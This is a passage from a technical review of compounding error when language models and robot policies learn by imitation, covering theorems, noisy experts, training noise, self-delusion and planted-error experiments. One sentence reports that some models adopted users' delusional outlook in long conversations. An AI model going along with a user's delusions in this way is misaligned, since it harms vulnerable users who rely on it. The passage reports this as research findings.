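Switching to log loss doesn't seem to explain the good results. In Walker2d and in a driving game with obstacles, learners trained on squared error did about as well as those trained on log loss. Log loss did have a practical advantage in Walker2d, because its value on held-out runs predicted the learner's reward well, while squared error predicted it less well. An estimate of the Hellinger distance predicted reward well under both training methods.

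The results were less clear-cut in the language task, where the model received a string of opening and closing brackets of three types and had to close every bracket in the right order. Expert and learner were small transformers based on GPT-2, and a valid completion earned one mark. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the learner's loss rose as the required completion got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, which makes the expert a more complicated function to learn. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also rises with length. In the driving game, both the loss and this measure rose only a little.

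This explanation fits the theorem, in which C may grow with H, but the evidence for it is indirect. The measure describes the expert's weights, not what the learner failed to learn. The experiment also didn't compare late steps after a correct history with late steps after an error, so it can't rule out that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

### A fixed error per token still adds up

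The theorem compares learners trained on the same number of demonstrations, each as long as the task. If the number of training tokens is fixed instead, the bound grows with task length because longer demonstrations mean fewer of them. For example, 10 million tokens can make up 100,000 demonstrations of 100 tokens or 1,000 demonstrations of 10,000 tokens. In the example with a million policies, the bound is 0.14% with the shorter demonstrations and 14% with the longer ones.

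Under the theorem, a finished model's risk of departing from the expert can still grow with the length of its output. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the divergences at each token, measured on the expert's prefixes. A model with an average divergence of 0.0001 per token has a total of 0.01 over 100 tokens and 1 over 10,000. If the expert is deterministic and the error is spread evenly, the chance of departing from the expert's answer is 1% over 100 tokens and 63% over 10,000. The chance of matching the expert falls with length just as it would if mistakes were independent. The theorem does not cover a model that is trained on short answers and then asked for long ones.

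Imperfect training has a similar effect. Foster and colleagues show that if the learner's log loss is slightly above the minimum, the bound rises in proportion to R times the excess, with no factor of H. When they count wrong actions instead, a small excess can reduce performance by RH times the excess. But they measure the excess log loss per sequence and the excess of wrong actions per step. An excess log loss of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.1 over a 1,000-token sequence, so the total log loss already includes the factor of H.

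### Why KL divergence can grow when lost reward does not

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, May 2026) reports that the error from limited data must grow at least in proportion to H, even when all steps share parameters. This seems to contradict the theorem, but the paper measures error as the KL divergence between distributions over whole sequences, not as lost reward.

Two models with the same average divergence from the expert can fail at very different rates. Suppose answers are 1,000 tokens long, the expert is deterministic, and one prompt in 1,000 is of a kind the model never saw in training. On those prompts, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, and on all others it copies the expert perfectly. The divergence on the unfamiliar prompts is 1,000 × ln 2, or 693, which averages out to 0.69 over all prompts, but the model departs from the expert's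 answer on only 0.1% of them. A second model with a divergence of 0.69 on every prompt would have the same average and depart from the expert's answer half the time.

If the answers become ten times longer, the first model's average divergence rises to 6.9, while its failure rate stays at 0.1%. KL divergence keeps growing after an answer has already failed, but the reward lost on that answer cannot exceed the cap. The squared Hellinger distance is also bounded, and for the first model it is at most 0.002 at either length.

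Xu and colleagues' proof is also narrower than their headline result. At each step of their construction, the source uses a slightly uneven distribution, chosen separately from a set Π₀. The learner has to identify each choice from the data, and its mistakes add up to a divergence of at least a constant times H × ln|Π₀|/n. With H separate choices, H × ln|Π₀| equals ln|Π|, so this is the same growth that Foster and colleagues found for separate parameters.

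Xu and colleagues extend the bound to shared parameters with a construction in which the source's choice can differ at each step but the learner's must stay the same. Even the best shared policy then has a divergence of about the same size as the bound. The bound could therefore come entirely from the learner's inability to represent the source, so it doesn't show that limited data adds error of its own.

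*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports the conclusion more directly. It constructs a model class that has a single shared parameter and can represent the expert exactly. For any method of picking a policy from this class, there is an expert for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%. Foster and colleagues had also expected KL divergence to depend inherently on length. So the factor of H is real for KL divergence, and it is compatible with a bound on lost reward that has no such factor.

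Chen and colleagues observed the same split in an experiment. They trained models on graph reasoning problems of different lengths and measured the KL divergence and what they call *coverage*, the chance that an answer drawn from the data is at least N times less probable under the model than under the data's own distribution. A low value means that drawing about N answers from the model and keeping the best is likely to work. At the end of training, the divergence increased in proportion to problem length, while coverage was about the same at every length.

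The theorems above describe the policy that fits the demonstrations best, but training may not find it. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which poor coverage persists in proportion to H under plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each sequence and goes through the data once. Some prompts produce adjustments that grow with sequence length, so keeping training stable requires a small step size, which slows learning on the other prompts. Rescaling the adjustments to a similar size removes the dependence on length in their analysis. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, does something loosely similar.

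## When compounding error returns: limited models, noisy experts and unstable training

The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved assumes that the learner can represent the expert, that the expert behaves as we want the learner to behave, that training finds the policy that best fits the demonstrations, and that the demonstrations cover the task the learner will face. The guarantee also works best when actions come from a finite list. Language model training usually breaks at least one of these conditions, and the resulting increase in error ranges from a factor of H to exponential growth.

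### Models that cannot represent the expert

*Misspecification* is the case in which no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A small student that copies a large teacher is one example, and a model of all the text on the internet is another. The learner can then at best match the closest policy available to it. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far short of this it falls with an *approximation factor* C:

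learner's D² ≤ C × (smallest D² of any available policy) + error from limited data

D² is again the squared Hellinger distance from the expert over whole sequences. If C is a small constant, the learner gets about as close to the expert as its design allows. If C grows with H, a model that is good enough for short answers may be poor at long ones.

Log loss can make C grow with H because, like KL divergence, it keeps growing after an answer has failed. Suppose the expert is deterministic, one prompt in 1,000 is unusual, and training can produce only two models. Model A copies the expert perfectly on ordinary prompts but gives each correct token a probability of 0.01 on unusual ones. Model B gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 on unusual prompts, but on every ordinary prompt it has a 50% chance of getting one decisive token wrong. A fails on 0.1% of prompts and B on about half.

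| Answer length | Average log loss of A | Average log loss of B | Model that training picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.46 | 0.76 | A |
| 1,000 tokens | 4.61 | 1.39 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at about 177 tokens. More data would not help, because these are already averages over all prompts. The problem arises only with misspecification, because a model that could represent the expert would have a log loss of zero and beat both. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C for log loss can grow in proportion to H even when every model assigns every token a reasonable probability. If some models assign zero probability to tokens the expert uses, C can be infinite.

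The demonstrations in this example do contain enough information to choose A. A method from statistics called the *ρ-estimator* extracts it by comparing candidates in pairs. For each demonstration, let x be the probability one candidate gave to the whole sequence, divided by the probability its rival gave. The candidate's score is

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

Scores lie between −1 and 1, and lower is better. The estimator picks the candidate whose highest total score against any rival is lowest. Against B, model A scores about −0.17 on each ordinary demonstration and nearly 1 on an unusual one. Over 1,000 typical demonstrations, its total is about −170, whether answers have 100 tokens or 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this method achieves a constant C for any set of policies.

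The ρ-estimator is impractical for large neural networks because training would have to search for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time. It can still choose among a few trained models, and the paper uses it this way to make log loss more reliable. A second improvement suits distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are available. It mixes a little of the teacher's probability for each token into the student's before computing the loss, so no single token can produce an enormous loss. With both changes, C is still roughly proportional to H.

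A further theorem explains why such repairs can't do better than this. It covers any method that chooses the policy for each step using only the expert's behaviour up to that step and the policies it has already chosen for earlier steps. When each step has its own parameters, this includes every training objective that adds up separate losses for each token. For some problems, C must be at least proportional to H under any such method, even if the learner knows the expert's behaviour up to each step perfectly.

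This barrier is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem. The proof requires separate parameters for each step, whereas a transformer shares its parameters across steps. The best policy in the construction also has a D² of only 2^(−H). For H = 100, even a hundred times that is about 10^(−28), so the theorem rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't demonstrate a noticeable loss. The failure of log loss in the two-model example doesn't depend on separate parameters or such a small D².

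Rohatgi and colleagues study simple models whose token probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume, as some cryptography does, that no fast algorithm can learn a hidden parity rule (whether a secret subset of bits has an odd or even sum) from noisy examples. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant C. The result does not rule out a factor such as √H, and it does not apply when the learner sees the expert's probabilities. With a vocabulary of two tokens, fitting blocks of K tokens together reduces C to about H/K, but the running time grows very quickly with K.

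Every language model is misspecified to some degree. If even the best available model differs noticeably from human writers over a long document, the smallest D² is close to its maximum of 2, and the bound is vacuous whatever C is. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt that this measure of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining. It fits narrower tasks better, such as teaching a small model to reproduce a larger one's solutions to school maths problems.

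### Experts that make mistakes

A learner that matches its expert also matches the expert's mistakes. Developers often want something better than the demonstrations, such as a model that reasons like a careful mathematician from solutions that contain slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* models this with a clean expert that the learner never observes directly. At each step, the learner's data come from

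noisy expert = (1 − η) × clean expert + η × noise

where η is the chance that noise supplies the action. The learner must earn as much reward as the clean expert.

In recorded demonstrations, a noisy action becomes part of the history for every later step. The chance that a run of H steps contains no noise is (1 − η)^H, and in the worst case only noise-free runs show what the clean expert does near the end. The paper proves that the number of demonstrations needed can therefore grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), even when the learner knows both η and the distribution of the noise.

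| Steps | Factor when η = 0.01 | Factor when η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 169 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2 × 10²² |

With η = 0.05 and 100 steps, only one demonstration in 169 is free of errors. Discarding the flawed ones doesn't solve the problem, because it removes nearly all the data.

If the learner acts and queries the noisy expert, as in DAgger, the noise no longer accumulates, because a bad answer at step 10 doesn't affect the state at step 11. The number of rounds needed is then at most proportional to H²/(1 − η)², which is polynomial in H.

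If the clean expert is deterministic, the dependence on H can disappear, even when the learner doesn't know the noise. Let α be an upper limit on the noise rate, and suppose no single action receives more than a fraction ρ of the noise. The theorem requires α(1 + ρ) < 1, or equivalently 1 − α > αρ, which ensures that the correct action is always more probable than any wrong one. For α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the noise multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by about 1.1 at any length. Queries are valuable here because of the noise, since with a clean expert they could not improve on demonstrations in the worst case.

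The paper turns this analysis into a training method called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). Its theoretical version keeps a weight for every possible policy, which a neural network cannot do. The version used in the experiments works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer, always taking its most probable token.
2. The noisy teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every prefix in that answer.
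3. Gradient descent reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.

Standard on-policy distillation differs mainly in the first step, where it samples tokens from the student's probabilities. A student that has learned the teacher's noise then generates noisy prefixes. Taking the most probable token instead removes that noise as long as the right token remains the most probable.

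In the first test, small transformers had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out their intermediate results. With a clean expert, most methods worked, and plain training on demonstrations learned fastest. The noisy expert had a 0.2 probability of error at each token and produced only random tokens after its first error. With this expert, both versions of NAIL, one weighting the KL divergence by the teacher's probabilities and one by the student's, reached perfect accuracy. Training on demonstrations and both versions of standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

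This noise is designed to be close to the worst case. Even if the working took only 31 tokens, about one demonstration in 1,000 would be free of errors, and everything after an error is useless. In ordinary text, a person who makes a typing mistake usually carries on sensibly, so a model can still learn from the rest.

The second test used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as student. The "clean" teacher sampled at temperature 1 and solved 59.89% of the problems. The "noisy" teacher was the same model at temperature 4, which makes its probabilities much more even, and it solved none. All the on-policy methods clearly beat training on demonstrations when the teacher was clean, but only the version of NAIL that weights by the student's probabilities was effective with the noisy teacher.

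A student can learn from a teacher that never gets an answer right because raising the temperature changes the teacher's token probabilities but not their order. The teacher's most probable token at each prefix is therefore the same as before. The test shows that a student can recover good answers when the teacher's errors come from random sampling. It provides no evidence about a teacher that gives a wrong token the highest probability, which is the more troublesome kind of mistake.

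Language model training almost certainly involves some noise, because people make mistakes and developers often sample their teachers' answers at random. If one token in 1,000 is noisy, the worst-case factor is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The actual factor should be far lower where the text after a mistake remains informative, and highest in long calculations where one wrong value makes every later step wrong.

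### Training that never quite settles

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually trains on small random batches of data, and the randomness makes the weights jitter around a good solution. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* that this jitter can greatly affect performance on long tasks while barely changing the training loss.

The researchers used Walker2d, the simulated walking task that Foster and colleagues later used to test the effect of length. To make imitation as easy as possible, they chose a deterministic expert, a learner with the same kind of network as the expert, and 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly during training, but the reward fluctuated sharply, sometimes from one update to the next. When the researchers took a good set of weights and shifted it slightly in different directions,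 the loss changed almost linearly, while the reward changed erratically.

Block and colleagues ran 278 variations of the experiment to find the cause of the swings. The swings continued when every update used fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Different network designs and standard methods against overfitting did not remove them either. Larger batches and a faster reduction of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) helped, but slowed training. Because both reduce small random changes in the weights, Block and colleagues attribute the swings to these changes, which the walker's movement then amplifies.

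A cheaper remedy is to keep a running average of the weights alongside the weights that training adjusts:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights

With a small γ, the average covers many updates, and their random errors largely cancel. Averaging reduced the swings in every setup and never lowered performance. Its benefit is easiest to see when a small change in the weights can sharply lower performance. For example, if a walker stays upright only when a weight lies in a narrow range, SGD may keep jumping in and out of that range while the average stays inside it.

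Block and colleagues also trained language models with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They generated text by always taking the most probable token. One story begins with a boy and his dog finding a ball near a pit. After one update, the model continued with a girl joining their game. After the next, the ball fell into the pit and a friendly frog brought it back, though the loss had barely changed. Averaging the weights made generation more stable and gave the model with the lowest loss.

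The language experiment measured how much the stories differed, though, and either story is acceptable. Always taking the most probable token also exaggerates the effect. If "walk" has a probability of 0.501 and "run" 0.499, a tiny change in the weights can switch the choice and alter the text that follows. A model that samples would still pick each word about half the time. Its average reward changes little as long as the probabilities of whole sequences change little, because the total reward is bounded.

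Optimisation noise therefore seems less dangerous for finished language models than for robot controllers. The swings in Walker2d also shrank as the learning rate fell to zero, and language model developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The noise matters more in experiments that compare training methods on long tasks, because if each method is judged by a single checkpoint, a difference between them may be due to when training stopped.

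### Actions on a continuous scale

A walker's joints take forces on a continuous scale, so a learner is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such small errors can grow exponentially, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is *stable*, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. If the learner's policy is also smooth and simple, its error when it acts can be at least proportional to 1.05^H times its error on the demonstrations, up to a cap. This factor is about 130 for H = 100. If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, the factor becomes 2^H, and no method that learns only from the expert's recorded runs can avoid it.

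A simplified version of their argument uses a single number x that the learner should keep near zero. At each step, the system multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, then adds the learner's action. The learner doesn't know which sign applies. If the learner's action is k times x, setting k = −1.1 brings x to zero in the first system but multiplies it by −2.2 at every step in the second. Whatever k is, the size of x grows by at least 10% per step in one of the two systems. At that rate, a starting error of 0.001 grows to more than 13 after 100 steps.

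The expert knows the sign, but its demonstrations keep x at exactly zero, so the learner can't infer the sign from them. In the full proof, each of the two systems is stable if left alone, but the demonstrations require the learner to act in other directions, and any smooth policy that copies those actions destabilises one of the two systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, plain training on demonstrations did worse over long runs than random actions, and its errors grew during training while its validation loss fell.

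This argument doesn't carry over directly to text. When a model picks the expert's token, its next prefix is identical to the expert's, so there is no error to amplify until it picks a different token. With continuous actions, a learner's average error can be arbitrarily small while its probability of matching the expert exactly is still zero. The classical bound and the newer one both depend on that probability, so they give no useful guarantee in this case.

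Models that control robots by producing tokens fall between the two cases, because software has to round each continuous action to the nearest available token. This rounding leaves a small error even if the model predicts every token correctly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with H if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that without such conditions, the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

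Exponential growth in error is avoidable if the demonstrations show how the expert handles small disturbances. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple way to collect such demonstrations in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the expert controls the robot, software adds a little random noise to each action before the robot carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to return.

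Their theorem covers a learner trained on an equal mixture of noisy and undisturbed runs. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, the learner's total squared error is at most proportional to H/σ² times its error on the training data, where σ is the size of the noise. The undisturbed runs are necessary because noise shifts the robot's average path, so a learner that saw only noisy runs might never find out exactly where the expert would have gone without noise. Unlike DAgger, the method needs no runs by the learner and no repeated rounds of questions to the expert.

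In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, adding enough noise to the expert's actions worked about as well as more complex interactive methods, but recording the noisy actions as the ones the expert intended led to very poor performance. Zhang and colleagues also studied *action chunking*, in which the learner commits to several actions before looking at the state again. This prevents exponential error growth in systems that are stable by themselves, because the learner has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, which is not stable by itself.

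The equivalent for text would be to insert a wrong token into an expert's answer and train only on what the expert writes next. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this would work. Its proof depends on disturbances small enough for the expert's response to be almost linear, and a token change, such as replacing "6" with "5" in a calculation, can't be made arbitrarily small.

### Skills learned separately

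The remaining assumption is that the demonstrations resemble the task. Developers often break it by training a model on short exercises and then asking it to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, derive a bound for this case. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-step training exercises. For a task of H dependent steps,

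chance of failure ≤ coverage factor × ε

The *coverage factor* is the largest ratio, among situations that can arise in a correct run, of a situation's expected number of appearances per run to its share of the training exercises. It is at least H if the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake.

Suppose a task has 10 steps and ε is 1%. If the exercises contain the same mixture of situations as the task, the coverage factor is 10 and the model fails at most 10% of the time. Now suppose one situation occurs once in every run but makes up only one exercise in 1,000. The coverage factor is then at least 1,000, so the bound exceeds 100%. A model that always got this situation wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the exercises, yet it could fail every full task.

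The factor includes only situations that arise before any mistake. So on a long task, a model can encounter unfamiliar prefixes even if everything it has written is correct. This is a different problem from exposure bias, and training the model on its own mistakes wouldn't necessarily solve it.

He and colleagues tested the effect with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on operations that change data structures such as arrays and search trees. They trained one copy on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences in which each operation used the result of the previous one. Both copies were trained by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, with a reward for a correct final answer. Training on single operations made the model better at them but carried over poorly to sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Training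 on sequences improved performance on both single operations and sequences.

The gap was widest on a task that required combining results from separate branches of a calculation. All versions were almost perfect at individual steps. On longer full tasks, the accuracy of the version trained on single steps fell to nearly zero. The version trained on full tasks did much better, but its accuracy also declined sharply with length. Because the experiment graded only final answers, the results don't show whether later steps failed because they were unfamiliar or because an earlier error had made their input wrong.

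Transfer runs in this direction because, if a mistake at the first step always ruins the task, a model that usually completes the task must usually get the first step right. A model that usually gets single steps right may still often fail the whole task.

A smaller test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models turn requests into calls to software functions, showed the same pattern. Training on requests that needed one call carried over poorly to requests that needed several. But the requests with several calls came from the benchmark's "parallel" categories, where one call doesn't use another's result, so the test is better evidence of poor coverage than of compounding errors.

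## Why an accurate predictor may continue a mistake instead of correcting it

The bounds so far measure how much worse a model does than the people who wrote its training text. A model that predicted that text perfectly would do no worse than they did, but it could still follow one mistake with another, because mistakes cluster in the text. A page with one arithmetic error is more likely than an average page to have a careless author, and so to contain a second error. A good predictor learns this pattern and applies it to its own output, so an error early in an answer can make later errors more likely.

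### Estimating the author from the errors

Suppose 90% of authors are careful and get 1% of steps wrong, while 10% are careless and get 50% wrong. A predictor that knows these figures, but not who wrote the text, should expect the first step to be wrong with probability

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

Now suppose the first step is wrong. Careless authors account for 0.05 of the 0.059, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this author is careless rises from 10% to 0.05/0.059, or 84.7%. The predicted error rate for the next step is

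0.153 × 0.01 + 0.847 × 0.5 = 0.425

One error raises the predicted chance of a further error from 5.9% to 42.5%. In this example an author's errors are independent of one another, so the whole increase comes from the predictor's updated estimate of who is writing.

| Steps so far | Chance that the author is careless | Predicted error rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.9% |
| One error | 84.7% | 42.5% |
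| One error, then three correct steps | 41.7% | 21.4% |
| One error, then six correct steps | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Ten correct steps, then one error | 0.6% | 1.3% |

An error multiplies by 50 the odds that the author is careless, and a correct step roughly halves them, so about six correct steps cancel one error. An error after a long correct record has little effect.

These predictions are right for someone reading a stranger's text. If a model samples from them, the chain rule guarantees that its answers have the same mixture as the training data. About one answer in ten looks like a careless author's work, so errors cluster, but the error rate averaged over all answers stays at 5.9% at every step, the same as the average author's.

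That balance fails when a slip has another cause, such as a gap in the model's knowledge or an experimenter who planted it. The model still predicts a higher error rate even though no careless author is involved, so each extra slip tends to lead to more.

### Chess models that estimate skill

Karvonen (*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, 2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games. The records listed only the moves, but the larger model learned to estimate the players' skill. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% using the activations of an untrained network.

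Karvonen then started games from positions reached by 20 random moves. The model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish was 16.7%, down from 69.6% in normal games, and the classifier labelled 99.4% of the random openings as low-skill. Adding a vector that represents high skill to the model's activations raised the win rate to 43.2%, recovering about half of the loss without further chess training. The rest of the loss may have occurred because the positions were unusual.

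A model can also play badly while it still represents what it needs to play well. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts a chess player's move given the player's rating, in positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its activations about equally well at every rating. Retraining only the output layer raised accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. But Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so this experiment doesn't show that earlier mistakes make a model play worse.

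### Observation and intervention

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that a model should not treat its own output as evidence the way it treats other people's. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and their results learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

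If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, because the expert chose the box knowing where the prize was. The expert's choice is an *observation* from which the model can infer the prize's location. If the model itself picks box 1 at random, the chance of a prize is still 50%, because the pick didn't depend on where the prize was. Such a pick is an *intervention*, an action that sets a variable without regard to its usual causes, written do(a). A model that treats its own choice as an observation predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *delusion*.

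Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. The two ways of updating are

observation: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second formula omits P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would take this action. The model can still learn from the consequences of what it does, but not from the fact that it did it.

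Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries a machine and loses. The loss should divide the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any one of the others, by three. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss. In one run, the model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it came to favour the best machine.

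More feedback does not always stop a learner from repeating a mistake. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test for 2,000 steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some settings, a learner that used the observation formula kept repeating its first random choice and was right only a fifth of the time. A learner that used the intervention formula matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information.

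In text, θ can be any fact that the writers knew but the model lacks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs the guess "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know the name, so in human text a name is good evidence of who the author is. The model therefore uses its own guess as evidence and continues as though Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context already establishes the hidden fact.

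Treating output as an intervention would not solve the problem of the careless author. The predicted error rate would stay at 5.9% after a slip, but also after any number of correct steps. The chance of ten correct steps in a row would be 54%, compared with 81% for a model that samples from the ordinary predictions and 90% for one that always imitates a careful author. Intervention is the right treatment for facts about the world, such as where the prize is, but developers would rather set the author's skill in advance.

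### Training a model to discount its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*, which works much like DAgger. The model acts, and it is trained with log loss to predict what the expert would have done at each point. The expert must know the hidden fact, which the model never sees.

The model chose the actions in the history without access to θ, so those actions carry no information about θ, and training teaches the model not to use them as evidence. The model learns to predict observations, such as the contents of a box, as usual.

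DAgger, however, is meant to deal with unfamiliar states, so its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But delusion remains no matter how accurate the predictor is.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the expert made that recording when the prize was in box 2.

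Douglas and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, training a model on the results of its own actions. Their experts opened padlocks with 15 switches, and the correct positions of the last five were random and hidden from the model. A small transformer trained on these games predicted that its own guesses would open the padlock, whether or not they were right. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled, and the KL divergence between the predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. This reduced the model's false confidence, but it still found the right code only about 17% of the time, compared with 16% before, because the last five positions were still hidden from it.

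### Causal confusion

In robotics, a closely related problem is called *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on, and so fail to brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the same model has to learn when to brake from what is on the road.

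To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the learner's input in several control tasks and Atari games. The learners then needed many more demonstrations to do as well as they did without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the learner with the extra input predicted held-out expert moves better but scored worse when it played.

The learner in the car has all the information it needs but relies on the wrong part, while the learner with the two boxes lacks the information. In both cases, a trace of an earlier action is a reliable guide while the expert is in control, but not after the learner takes over.

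De Haan and colleagues tested a remedy in which they train a policy that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They then find the best subset by letting the policy act, or by asking an expert about states where policies using different subsets disagree. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action directly and uses only recorded demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such offline methods can have strong guarantees, because their analysis shows that preventing the problem in general requires interaction.

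### More data and examples of recovery

Training on more text of the same kind, or using a larger model, gives a better estimate of how the people who wrote the text would continue it. If the text contains no recoveries from mistakes, the estimate may not include any either. Published solutions are poor examples of recovery because their writers usually removed their mistakes before publishing.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that models completed programs correctly 41% to 55% of the time from a sound beginning, but only 0.5% to 3.1% of the time when the beginning contained a potential bug. They did better than that with no beginning at all (3.9% to 9.3%). The paper suggests that high-quality code rarely contains workarounds for bugs. An unrepaired bug can also make a program fail the tests by itself, so the drop doesn't measure how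 much the models inferred about the programmer.

Other text, such as edit histories, errata, forum threads and worked solutions in which a teacher catches a slip, does show mistakes being corrected. But an accurate predictor will correct mistakes often only if corrections commonly follow mistakes in its training data. In the example, even if every careful author corrected every slip, the predictor would give a correction only a 15% probability after a first-step error, because careless authors make 85% of those errors.

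Training on only the corrected version of code may not be enough to prevent a mistake either. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) studied one-line bugs in Java programs. When the training data contained only one version of a line, it was more often the fixed one, yet the models reproduced the buggy lines far more often than the fixes. This shows that exposure to correct code doesn't guarantee correct output, but it doesn't test recovery, because the code before these lines contained no planted error.

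Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can directly teach the model to recover from mistakes by training it on corrections. It can also make the model write like a competent author regardless of what the prefix contains. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) examined long conversations with users who held delusional beliefs. Some models adopted the outlook of the earlier conversation, while the safer ones often admitted their earlier mistakes and used their rapport with the user to redirect them.

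### How this differs from unfamiliar prefixes

If a model uses the prefix to make inferences about the author, even common mistakes should do harm, including on later steps that don't depend on them. This harm can increase as models become better predictors. Common mistakes would do little damage if the only problem were an unfamiliar prefix, because the training data would contain many like them.

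An experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) fits all three predictions. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, attempted 158 programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions that were either correct or subtly wrong. The bugs were of kinds common in public code, such as counting one item too many. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

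*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models wrote more correct code even after buggy examples. It attributes the widening gap between their performance after correct examples and after buggy ones to better imitation, since buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more buggy code. The researchers wrote the bugs in these examples, so the experiment doesn't show how Codex responded to bugs it wrote itself.

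If the author account is right, correct steps after a mistake should gradually restore accuracy, even though the mistake is still in the prefix. A mistake at the start should do more harm than the same mistake after many correct steps. The harm should also depend on who appears to have made the mistake, so a wrong line presented as a quotation from a struggling student should damage the model's later steps less than the same line in the model's own working.

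## Experiments that plant errors in a model's history

Mistakes can cluster in a model's output without one causing another. For example, a hard problem may lead to errors at both the start and the end of a solution. To test whether an earlier mistake makes later ones more likely, researchers write part of the model's history themselves. They give the model the same task with correct earlier answers and with wrong ones, and compare what it does next.

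Sinha and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user gives one word, and the model has to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and write the new total without showing its working.

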